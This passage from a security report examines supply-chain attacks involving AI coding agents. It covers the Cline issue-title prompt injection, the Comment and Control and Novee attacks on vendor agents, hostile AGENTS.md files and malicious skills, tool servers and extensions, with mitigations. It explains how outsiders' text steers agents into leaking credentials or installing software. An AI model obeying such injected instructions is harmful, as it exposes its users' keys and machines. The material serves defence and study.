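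The attackers therefore did not need to forge anything. An attestation that TanStack's workflow had built the package would have been true, but it would not have shown that the workflow was running someone else's code at the time. LiteLLM's admission that its pipeline signed the October release is firmer evidence of the same limit, because the company was describing its own pipeline.

After March, LiteLLM planned to add provenance so that users could confirm where a release came from and nobody could silently alter it afterwards. Provenance can do both, but in October the tampering happened before signing. An attestation may still help after such an attack, because investigators can use it to identify which workflow to examine.

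### Fixed versions, waiting periods and short-lived credentials

Pinning a package means specifying an exact version instead of accepting the newest. Projects that had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have installed the malicious releases, and pinning kept those releases out of the official Docker image in March. PyPI recommends recording each file's hash as well as its version number, so that the installer rejects a file whose contents have changed.

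The Trivy attack shows why a version number alone may not be enough. The attackers moved the tags for almost every version of the Trivy component, so a workflow that named one of those versions by its tag would have received malicious code. A workflow that named the exact commit by its hash would have kept the old code. PyPI had a similar but smaller gap, because a publisher could add new files to an old release. Larson reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, although it knew of no attack that had used this route.

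Pinning requires ongoing work. A pinned package keeps its old security flaws until someone updates it, and a project may have hundreds of packages to review. Pinning also would not have protected an engineer who updated LiteLLM during those two hours in October, because the engineer would have recorded the malicious package's hash.

A waiting period reduces that risk. The installer ignores any version published within, say, the last three days, which gives other people time to find and remove malware. The malicious releases with known exposure times were all available for well under three days.

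| Malicious release in 2026 | Time available | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March | 2 h 32 min | PyPI |
| Telnyx, a package hit in the same campaign | 3 h 42 min | PyPI |
| Axios on npm, March | A few hours | SecurityWeek |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October | 1 h 43 min | Jensen and Wang |
| LiteLLM Docker images, October | 2 h 34 min | The Hacker News |

Every case in the table was discovered quickly, so the table is biased in favour of waiting. Malware that stayed dormant for a week would get past a three-day rule.

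If everyone waited, malware could also take longer to discover. A user found the March malware only because he had installed it on the day it came out. But a security researcher reported the October release within half an hour, and PyPI automatically quarantined the Telnyx package in response to reports from researchers it trusts. Specialists who examine new releases can find much of the malware without ordinary users having to install it first.

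The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays fixes. If attackers are already exploiting a serious flaw in a package, waiting three days may be more dangerous than installing a new release. PyPI therefore advises developers to combine waiting with a scan for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose package updates, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. Somebody still has to make sure the scanner itself is safe, as LiteLLM's developers learned in March.

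Pinning and waiting protect people who install packages, but maintainers can also protect their users by changing how they publish. A traditional PyPI token is a password that works until someone cancels it, so a thief can use it months later. With Trusted Publishing, PyPI instead checks that a request comes from a particular workflow on a service such as GitHub, then issues a token that soon expires. The build environment therefore holds no lasting PyPI password for a malicious scanner to steal. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted Trusted Publishing after March.

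The arrangement ties a project to one of the four build services that PyPI supports and makes control of the workflow as valuable to an attacker as the password used to be. The attacker had that control in October. ThaiCERT also cites reports that the Mini Shai-Hulud malware stole the short-lived identity tokens that GitHub issues to running workflows. Their short lifetime gives little protection if malicious code is already running when GitHub issues them.

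PyPI suggests requiring a person to approve each release, preferably someone who logs in with a hardware key. This slows publishing, so LiteLLM had relaxed its own approval rule in the week of the October attack. In November, LiteLLM switched from signing releases with a stored key to a method that does not need one. That leaves no signing key to steal, but an intruder who controls the release workflow could still obtain a valid signature.

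## Bug reports and pull requests read by automated agents

The attackers who published malicious versions of LiteLLM first had to obtain somebody's credentials. A project that lets a coding agent read its bug reports may be easier for strangers to attack, because anyone with a free account can file a report.

GitHub users report bugs and request features by opening issues, and they propose code changes by opening pull requests. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports that 95 million public issues and pull requests were created there between June and September 2026, about 780,000 a day. To keep up, many maintainers now have agents label new issues, look for duplicates and review proposed changes.

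### From a bug report to a running agent

Suppose a stranger reports that a program crashes when it opens a large file. The issue starts one of the project's CI workflows, which combines the maintainers' instructions with the issue's title and text into a prompt for a model. The model may then read the code, run commands, add a label or post a reply. It has the workflow's access, which often includes a token for making changes on GitHub. A later job may act on the model's answer.

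Each step depends on a benign-input assumption.

| Step | What the maintainers assume |
|---|---|
| A new issue starts the workflow | People open issues only to report problems |
| The issue's text enters the prompt | The model will analyse the text and not obey it |
| The model uses its tools | It will use them only for the maintainers' task |
| Later jobs use the model's answer, or files from the same workflow | Anything the project's own workflow produced is safe |

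The assumption about later jobs is the easiest to miss. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's repository for its coding agent Codex. A model chose labels for each new issue, and a separate job applied them. The second job never read the issue, but an outsider could still influence what it did by influencing the model's choice of labels.

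### How Cline lost control of a release

Cline is an open-source coding agent for code editors and the command line. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's model Claude sorted new issues. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start this workflow and that Claude could run commands in it. The workflow had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared stored files with the job that published Cline's nightly builds. That job held the publishing tokens, so someone who gained control of the workflow could reach them.

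The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the problem within days and tested it on his own copy of the repository, where Claude followed his injected instructions in every attempt. According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), he reported it on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer a week later, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the workflow and began replacing its tokens.

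The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token and found no unauthorised releases. But its staff had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They had checked npm's organisation-wide token page, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one.

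At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The security company StepSecurity detected it 14 minutes later, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the unauthorised one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. PointGuard AI's *Cline CLI Supply Chain Attack Installs OpenClaw* reports around 4,000 downloads.

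The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, reports only one altered file. The file contained a new instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, alongside Cline.

### Did an issue title compromise 4,000 machines?

grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* has a headline that many people would recognise as the story of this incident. It is right about where the attack probably began, but it leaves out the token and makes the harm sound greater than it was.

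*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides the best evidence about the attacker's route. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account with a name resembling an official GitHub one had opened the issue on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published his blog post, so the post did not give the attacker the idea. The issue's title copied the text of Khan's tests. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Khan had run his tests in a public repository, and Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found them there.

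Khan had also noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly publishing jobs between 31 January and 3 February, which looked to him like signs of an intrusion. He wrote that he could not be sure the intruder had used the issue workflow, though it was "the most obvious path". The copied title, which Bargury found later, makes that path much more likely. Khan presumes that the person who opened the issue also published the release three weeks later, but this is less certain, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* lists the actor as unknown.

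The issue alone could not have caused the release on 17 February. If Cline had revoked the right token on 9 February, the token would have been useless eight days later. Cline had told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but the token allowed publishing without it. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* infers from the package's metadata that the attacker published with a long-lived token and so bypassed the maintainers' usual process. Revoking the right token would still not have made the workflow safe. If the odd failures do mark the theft, the thief had the token for about a week before anyone at Cline tried to revoke it, and could have published then.

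As with LiteLLM, the figure of 4,000 is a count of downloads, not machines. The security company Socket put Cline's normal traffic at around 90,000 npm downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so 4,000 is roughly the usual number. At least some of these downloads led to installations, since Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in new copies of OpenClaw that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

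Whether those machines were "compromised" depends on what one thinks of OpenClaw. Cline maintains that the release delivered no malicious code and never affected its editor extensions, and Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low. Gooding, in *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*, regards OpenClaw as a security risk, though not malware, because it has broad access to the computer it runs on. That seems a fair objection to calling the release harmless, since nobody had asked for the program. Users were still lucky, because an attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords. Before 9 February, an attacker could also have used the other exposed tokens to reach Cline's editor extensions, which had passed five million installations.

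Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point. The same account had recently probed a test repository that the software company New Relic set up for bug hunters. Like the outsider who registered PyTorch's missing package name in 2022, the attacker acted without the consent of the people affected. The assumption that an agent with powerful tools can safely read anyone's bug report is therefore graded "broken in an incident", even though part of the attack route is inferred.

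### Agents from Anthropic, Google, GitHub and OpenAI

Cline's workflow was unusually permissive, but researchers have found the same weakness in agents from much larger companies. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack method he named "Comment and Control", which he developed with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the affected products as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. An attacker could make each one leak the project's access keys by placing text in issues, pull requests or comments.

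In a post reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Guan argues that the products share a design in which the agent has both tools and credentials while it reads outsiders' text as part of its task.

Google paid a bounty of $1,337, according to a press report carried by ThreatCluster. GitHub already filtered the credentials its agent could see, scanned the agent's output for secrets and restricted its network connections, but Guan reported getting past these protections. Anthropic responded by adding a warning to its documentation that the review tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should only review trusted pull requests, according to the news site Daily AI Bites. This advice is hard for open-source projects to follow because pull requests from strangers are the ones that most need a security review.

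In August, Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented further attacks at the Black Hat conference. He had tested the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents on the companies' own repositories with default settings, so the vendors could not blame a customer's configuration. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes the common fault. One part of the product marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that label to do something more powerful than the label was meant to cover. In OpenAI's case, two runs of an agent shared a workspace, so an attacker could get the first run to leave instructions in a file that the second run, which had more privileges, trusted.

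All three vendors made changes. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed which material its agent trusts when it runs unsupervised. OpenAI split its workflow into isolated stages. Anthropic issued several patches, and Meged found a new way in after each of the first two. These fixes do not automatically reach everyone who copied the old settings. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. Meged said that anyone who deploys an agent will "inherit every assumption that the developer made for you".

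Codex also had a command injection flaw, which an attacker could exploit without persuading a model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) explains that Codex carries out each task in a container, where it copies the repository and logs in to GitHub with a short-lived token. Codex needs to know which branch, or parallel version of the code, to use, and it passed the branch's name to the system's command interpreter without checking it. The developers had treated the name as a harmless label, but whoever chose it could include a command that stole the token.

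Phantom Labs, the research team at the security company BeyondTrust, reported this to OpenAI in late December 2025 and published its findings the following March. SecurityWeek reports that the team demonstrated the theft with a branch name that looked normal on screen. *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (2026) notes that an attacker needed write access to the repository. The flaw therefore mattered more to companies where many people share a repository. The fix that works for databases also works here, although it does not work for prompt injection.

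The assumptions behind the Comment and Control, Novee and Codex findings are all graded "shown on a live system by researchers".

### How many projects are exposed, and how many attackers have tried

Wang and colleagues searched for the weakness on a larger scale by analysing the files of 13,392 workflows that used AI components. They traced whether an outsider's text could reach a model and then affect something the workflow did. Without counting restrictions such as a check on who had started the workflow, this was possible in 881 workflows. Effective restrictions protected 362 of these. The researchers reviewed the other 519 by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows collected.

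In 419 of the 496 cases, the outsider influenced a later script through the model's answer. The most common possible effect was a change on GitHub, such as a new label or comment (391 cases), but 307 cases involved running commands or other tools.

The researchers did not attack these projects, and they acknowledge that some workflows might be hard to exploit, for example because a needed credential is missing. Running a workflow is a firmer test. *GitInject* (2026) describes a tool that does this in temporary repositories, where permissions and credentials behave as they do in a real project. Its developers have used it to study configurations for four AI providers.

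Khan's trouble getting an answer from Cline was not unusual. Other people had already reported 153 of the 496 exploitable cases, and these remained unfixed. Wang and colleagues chose 187 of the rest to report first, but 102 of the repositories had no private way to report them. They had received 26 responses by the time they wrote, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the problems.

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for attempted attacks hidden in text that GitHub does not display to human readers but that an agent receives. After checking the candidates by hand, they found 43 attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items. Their classifiers had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but only 32 of those were real.

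Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, while the rest addressed any coding agent that might read the text, including assistants on developers' own machines. Nineteen of the attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. The most common aim was to steal credentials, but one account planted requests for agents to star its repositories, GitHub's equivalent of liking them. In a small Discord game where a coding agent implements players' feature requests, one player asked for a command that would secretly award that player a million points.

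Nakibly and Babo don't report whether the original attacks worked. They replayed the attacks offline against five models and report successes against one small, fast model, which carried out 19% of them. This suggests that most of the attacks would fail against a stronger model. But attackers can keep trying, and maintainers have a reason to use small models for routine sorting, since small models are cheap.

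The count is also a minimum. It covers only hidden text, so it would exclude the Cline attack, which was in plain view in an issue's title. The archive the researchers used for comments also misses much of GitHub's activity.

The study found that two thirds of the hidden text addressed to AI consisted of notes that projects had left for their own agents, for example to claim a task or hand it over. Forty-seven of these notes, across ten projects, recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can write a note that looks the same, so an agent that believes such a note is assuming that it came from the project. Attackers may also come to exploit this assumption.

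### Limiting what a stranger's text can reach

The most direct remedy is to control who can start the agent. A workflow can check that the person has permission to change the repository, or wait until a maintainer adds a label. Wang and colleagues found that only 21 of 1,033 AI components for GitHub workflows offered explicit control over who could use them. Only 56 of the 881 workflows that passed outsiders' text to a model had an effective check written into the workflow itself, so the components' default settings matter more than advice to maintainers. But a default helps only if people keep it, and Cline had set its component to admit everyone even though the component could restrict access.

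Cline had an understandable reason to let its agent read bug reports from strangers, since an agent that sorts reports is of little use if it ignores them. Asking a maintainer to approve each issue first is a compromise, but the maintainer may approve an issue without seeing the hidden text in it. Removing hidden comments before the agent reads the issue closes that gap, and no attack succeeded in Nakibly and Babo's replays once they did this. It would not have stopped the attack on Cline, which was in the issue's visible title.

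If strangers must be able to start the agent, it should have as few permissions as possible. Khan advised Cline to let its agent read files and use a few necessary GitHub functions, but not run commands or edit anything. Read-only access does not fully protect secrets. After Anthropic removed Claude Code's ability to run commands freely, Meged still extracted secrets through read operations that the product approved automatically. An agent that can read a key and post a public reply can leak the key, so it is safer to keep keys out of the workflow.

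Restricting the model's answer also helps. If a later job accepts only labels from a fixed list, the worst a stranger can do through that route is cause a wrong label. Wang and colleagues recommend this restriction. They warn against relying on a sentence in the prompt that tells the agent to ignore injected instructions, as many of the vulnerable workflows did, because the model that has to follow that sentence also reads the attacker's text.

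Finally, maintainers can separate the agent from the jobs that publish software. Cline's sorting workflow was given limited permissions, but it shared stored files with the publishing job and could affect that job through them. Khan recommended that jobs with publishing tokens never reuse stored files, even if this makes builds a few minutes slower. He also suggested publishing nightly builds under a separate identity, because Cline's nightly tokens could also publish production releases. Cline stopped using shared files in its publishing jobs on the day of his disclosure. After the unauthorised release, it also replaced its static npm tokens, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*.

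## Coding assistants on developers' machines

A coding assistant is a coding agent that a developer starts on their own computer, usually from a code editor or the command line. Unlike an agent that sorts bug reports in a workflow, an assistant normally has the developer's access, which may include private repositories, cloud accounts and the keys for publishing software or models.

### What an assistant takes in

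Suppose an engineer downloads a stranger's training library, opens the folder in an editor and asks an assistant to get it running. The assistant reads the source files and documentation as material to analyse. It also looks for a project instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that explains how to build and test the project. According to OpenAI's documentation, cited in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), Codex reads these files before doing any work. The stranger wrote both the source code and the instruction file, but the assistant treats the instruction file much like a request from the engineer.

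The engineer may also have installed add-ons such as extensions, skills and tool servers. An extension is a program that adds features to an editor, and many assistants are extensions. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an assistant loads for a particular task. A tool server is a program that gives an assistant new functions, such as searching a database or sending email. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024.

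| Input | How the editor or assistant treats it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Source files and documentation | Content, though the model may follow instructions hidden in it | Anyone whose changes the project accepts |
| Project instruction file | Instructions | The same people, and any program that can write to the folder |
| Project settings | Settings, some of which can start programs | The same people and programs |
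| Extension | Code | Its publisher; the store that supplies it |
| Skill | Instructions, often with code | Its publisher; the registry |
| Tool server | Code, if it runs on the developer's machine; its replies also enter the model's input | Whoever publishes or runs it |

Assistants usually ask before running a risky command, and some run commands in a sandbox. These limits apply to actions the model chooses, not to editor extensions, which are ordinary programs with the developer's permissions. The security company LayerX found that Cursor, an AI code editor, kept users' API keys and session tokens in storage that any installed extension could read.

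Claude Code's editor extensions once accepted connections on the developer's machine without checking where those connections came from. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains that a malicious website could connect to the extension and potentially run commands. Anthropic released a fix in June 2025, and the extension stores no longer carry the vulnerable versions.

Developers who use these tools assume that an extension came from the publisher named on it, that the instructions in a folder came from someone they trust, and that a skill or tool server does only what its description says.

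### The altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace distributed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The attack began at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for its customers.

Cursor had given Fireworks a key to online storage. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, Fireworks exposed the key and an attacker used it to copy the files stored there. The files were records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025. Cursor was allowed to train models on them because the users had not turned on its Privacy Mode.

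Some of the session records still contained working credentials. Fewer than 0.05% of users had any records in the storage, and less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed, but this was enough for the attacker to get into several online services that Cursor's staff used. There the attacker found old source code, customer support emails and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.

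Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry run by the Eclipse Foundation, and caches copies so that it doesn't have to fetch them each time. One of the stolen credentials gave access to this cache. The attacker replaced copies of the Claude Code extension there but did not alter Open VSX.

Cursor's *Security notice*, first published on the day of the attack, says the altered extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. The extension collected details about the computer and tried to set up remote login for the attacker. On most machines the login could not have worked, because the malicious code contained errors and the extension lacked administrator rights. The extension still installed the attacker's login key, along with programs that kept running after the user removed the extension.

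Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 people were affected, based on requests for the altered versions, and says only that these users "potentially received" them. Some may not have chosen to update that day. A researcher quoted in The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) warned that anyone with automatic updates turned on could have received the malware.

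The attack depended on a series of parties trusting one another.

| Who trusted | Whom or what | What they took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Some of Cursor's users | Cursor | Credentials in their sessions and support emails would stay private |
| Cursor | Its own redaction | The records it shared held no working credentials |
| Cursor | Fireworks | The supplier would keep the storage key safe |
| Services used by Cursor's staff | Anyone with a valid credential | The person using it was its owner |
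| Cursor's marketplace | Its cache | The copies still matched those in Open VSX |
| The editor and its users | The marketplace | An extension with Anthropic's name came from Anthropic |

Fireworks also relied on suppliers it trusted. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered one intrusion on 6 October and suffered another on 23 and 24 October, when attackers got in through a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. Greig does not connect Cursor's key with either intrusion. Notion, which makes work software, also told its customers that the Fireworks breaches had affected some of them.

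The attack did not reach Anthropic's own release channels. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) cites a Microsoft statement that neither its Visual Studio Marketplace nor the Claude Code package on npm carried the altered copies. Microsoft added that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not compromised. Cursor says its own app and official updates were also safe because it ships them from a separate code hosting system that the attacker never entered. Cursor also checked every other extension in the marketplace and found them all authentic.

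Checking each download against a hash or signature from Open VSX would probably have exposed the altered copies, as long as the attacker could not also change the hash. A waiting period for new versions might not have helped, because the attacker seems to have altered copies of versions that Anthropic had already published, and a stored copy can be altered after the waiting period ends.

Cursor cut off Fireworks' access, replaced its credentials and rebuilt the marketplace. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November, and it blocked that attempt. The assumption that an extension comes from the publisher it names is graded "broken in an incident".

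### Earlier attacks through extensions and installed assistants

The first widely reported attack of this kind used an assistant's official release. In July 2025 an attacker added a prompt to the public code of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then released the prompt to users in version 1.84 of the extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In its security bulletin, Amazon blamed an access token in its build system that had more permissions than it needed. It also said that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so no customer lost anything. Mistakes by the attacker also prevented much of the harm in the Cursor attack.

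In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, on npm. The package compromise was ordinary, but the malware also looked for Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q on each machine. If it found one, it started the assistant with the usual permission requests turned off and told it to search for files that might hold passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then posted the collected data to public repositories on the victims' GitHub accounts.

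The malware could read the same files without an assistant. But an assistant can follow a general request to look for anything valuable, so the attacker doesn't have to list every possible file in advance. The assistants couldn't tell whether the user or another program on the machine had started them, and their makers had assumed the user would. That assumption is also graded "broken in an incident".

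Extension stores can also lead developers to the wrong extension without anyone breaking in. Cursor and several other AI editors are modified versions of Microsoft's VS Code, and they inherited its list of extensions to recommend for the files a developer has open. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports that Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae recommended extensions that were missing from Open VSX, the registry they used. A stranger could have registered one of the missing names and published anything under it, and the editors would have recommended it.

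The problem resembles the unregistered package name in PyTorch's nightly builds. Koi, the security company that found the missing extensions, says in *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* that it notified the Eclipse Foundation, which verified the names and added further protections. Koi published before all the editors' makers had replied because it considered the registry safe by then.

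*Flawed extension scanning*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes what seems to be a real attack of a similar kind. The user let Cursor import an extension from VS Code. Someone else had claimed the extension's name on Open VSX, and Cursor installed that person's extension instead, which the user says sent data to an outside website. This is one person's account, though the user examined the code before posting.

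Besides registering a missing name, an attacker can abuse Open VSX by using a leaked publishing token. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) confirms that a small number of Open VSX tokens had leaked after developers accidentally left them in public code. Anyone who found one could have used it to publish or change extensions.

### Skills and tool servers

A skill is harder to check than an ordinary package because a security tool has to assess written instructions as well as code. An instruction to copy a folder to an outside server could be part of a normal backup or a way to steal the folder.

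In February 2026 the security company Snyk published an audit of 3,984 skills from two public registries, ClawHub and skills.sh. It reported at least one critical problem in 534 of them (13.4%). These problems included malicious code, prompt injection and exposed secrets, such as a key left in a file, so the 13.4% includes skills from careless authors as well as attackers. Human reviewers confirmed that 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious, which is a better measure of how many attackers there were.

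Koi had just examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and called 341 (11.9%) malicious. It attributed 335 of those to a single campaign, without which the rate would have been about 0.2%. One attacker can change such figures a great deal when anyone can publish, so neither percentage reliably estimates the danger in registries generally. Both are also based on the skills available, while the risk to developers depends on which skills they install. ClawHub mainly serves users of OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, so its contents may not resemble the skills that professional developers use.

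A malicious tool server can do harm while appearing to work normally. In September 2025 Koi reported on an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let assistants send email through the Postmark service. Postmark had not published it. The first 15 versions worked as described. The next version also sent a hidden copy of every email to an address that the package's author controlled.

A developer who tested the server before that update would have found nothing wrong, and one who tested it afterwards would still have seen the emails arrive. Because of this case, the assumption that a skill or tool server does only what its description says is graded "broken in an incident".

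### The instruction file in a Downloads folder

Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported the clearest public case of a hostile project instruction file. In October 2026 its software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a known malicious npm package. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the attempted install to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file was written for Codex and looked like ordinary engineering notes.

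Forever Security argues that the Downloads folder is unusual because a website can save a file there without the user's approval. If someone later starts an agent in that folder, perhaps to tidy it, the agent may receive instructions written by a stranger. David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the company's demonstration page in several browsers. Brave asked before saving the file, while Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved it without asking but displayed a download notice.

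Forever Security ran the customer's file on an isolated machine and reports that Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used a harmless program in place of the malware. The company also wrote a different file for Claude Code, and Claude Code exposed a login token in about half of the tests. Forever Security found Claude Code harder to fool, but the two figures can't be fairly compared because the files and the aims of the attacks were different.

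The article's full title goes further than the evidence in saying that attackers are putting these files in people's Downloads folders from the web. Forever Security told BleepingComputer that it could not determine how the file had reached the customer's machine. Its demonstration shows that a website could have put the file there, but the customer might also have downloaded it as part of something else.

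The article's figures for how many people are exposed are also uncertain. It says in one place that half of the companies measured had employees using these assistants, and in another makes the much stronger claim that about half of the company's customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder. Both figures come from those customers, who may not be typical.

Forever Security reports that an outsider's file directed an agent on a real user's machine and that only separate software stopped the installation. The assumption that instructions in a folder come from someone the user trusts is therefore graded "broken in an incident", although the evidence comes from one company and one customer.

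### Who decides whether a folder is safe

When someone opens an unfamiliar folder, VS Code shows a prompt to check whether they trust the people who wrote its files. If they answer no, the editor opens the folder in a restricted mode that blocks the project's tasks and turns off many extensions. Claude Code and Codex show a similar prompt before they start work in a new folder. Cursor inherited the prompt from VS Code, but in September 2025 Oasis Security reported that Cursor shipped with it turned off, so opening a folder could run code from it.

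Vendors generally don't consider harm from the contents of a folder the user has marked as trusted to be a product flaw, because opening the folder was the user's decision. Cursor took a similar position on extensions when LayerX reported that any extension could read users' keys. According to ThreatCluster, Cursor acknowledged the problem but replied that users must define their own trust boundaries. Cursor had not changed how it stored the keys by 28 April 2026.

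Vendors fix flaws that bypass the user's decision about whether to trust a project. TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations* describes how Codex automatically ran commands from a project's configuration, so anyone who could change the project could run code on its developers' machines. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.23.0. In February 2026, the security company Check Point described flaws in Claude Code that let a project run commands or expose the user's Anthropic key before the user had said whether they trusted the project. Anthropic fixed those flaws.

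The vendors have a good case for their position. Developers need to run the code they work on, and no editor can determine whether a build script that deletes files is malicious or just removing its own leftover files. Asking about every file would teach people to click yes without reading. Even Forever Security, which has a commercial interest in emphasizing the danger, says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows an instruction file is working as designed.

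The main objection is that users cannot inspect what they approve. A project may contain thousands of files, and people often open it in an editor to find out what is in it. Even someone who read every file first could approve a harmful project. In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated an attack on Claude Code using a repository that contained no obviously malicious code. The assistant fetched the harmful part from elsewhere and ran it while following routine setup steps, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*.

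The contents of a folder can also change after the user has approved it. NVIDIA's security testers showed that a compromised package could plant instructions for Codex in an AGENTS.md file. They acknowledge that such an attacker can already run code on the machine, but the planted instructions could also affect code that Codex writes later, and the developer might put that code into a product.

Asking the user for approval again after each change would solve part of this problem. In 2025 Check Point found that Cursor asked users to approve a project's tool server only once, so someone with access to the project could get a harmless server approved and then replace it with a harmful one. Cursor now asks again when the server's settings change. The same rule would be tiresome for source files, which change all day, but practical for instruction files and settings because they change much less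 often.

The vendors' position is more convincing for a developer's own projects than for a stranger's code. A single yes-or-no question covers reading the files, following their instructions and running their programs, but a developer who only wants some code explained needs only the first. The question also doesn't cover extensions. People could have received the altered Claude Code extension even if they opened only their own folders that day, and those with automatic updates had no decision to make about installing it.

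## Code written by models

Developers usually treat the code an assistant writes as their own. They add it to the project, run it with the same access as the rest of the program, and may use it to train the next model. But a model's code can be harmful even if the developer's own company made the model. The model may make a mistake, follow misleading text such as a stranger's instruction file, or pursue a goal that nobody gave it. A missing permission check looks the same in all three cases, so a developer can't tell from the code alone why it is missing.

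Models often write more code than developers can examine closely, as they do with training text. Developers therefore assume that the packages named in the code exist, that the tests check what they are meant to check, and that a reviewer will notice any problem.

### How much code models now write

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The figure partly depends on what counts as code. Earlier that year, The Decoder reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's production code, and more than 90% if scripts and experiments were included. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements from OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

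*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Other changes at the company contributed to the rise. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5.

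The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change, did not rise. Developers tend to revert a change when it visibly breaks something, so a large increase in crashing code would probably have raised the share. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure does not capture defects, outages or code that is hard to maintain.

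The result provides almost no evidence about security. Somebody has to notice an insecure change before anyone can revert it, and code that lets one customer see another's invoices can work smoothly for years. A developer who finds such a flaw may fix it with a new change instead of reverting the original. People at the company were also reviewing a smaller share of the code by the end of the study, so they had less chance of noticing a flaw.

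### Package names that models invent

A model that writes code often generates instructions for installing packages, and sometimes these include a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. The installation then fails harmlessly, unless a stranger has registered the name. Slopsquatting is the practice of registering such names to attack people who install the packages.

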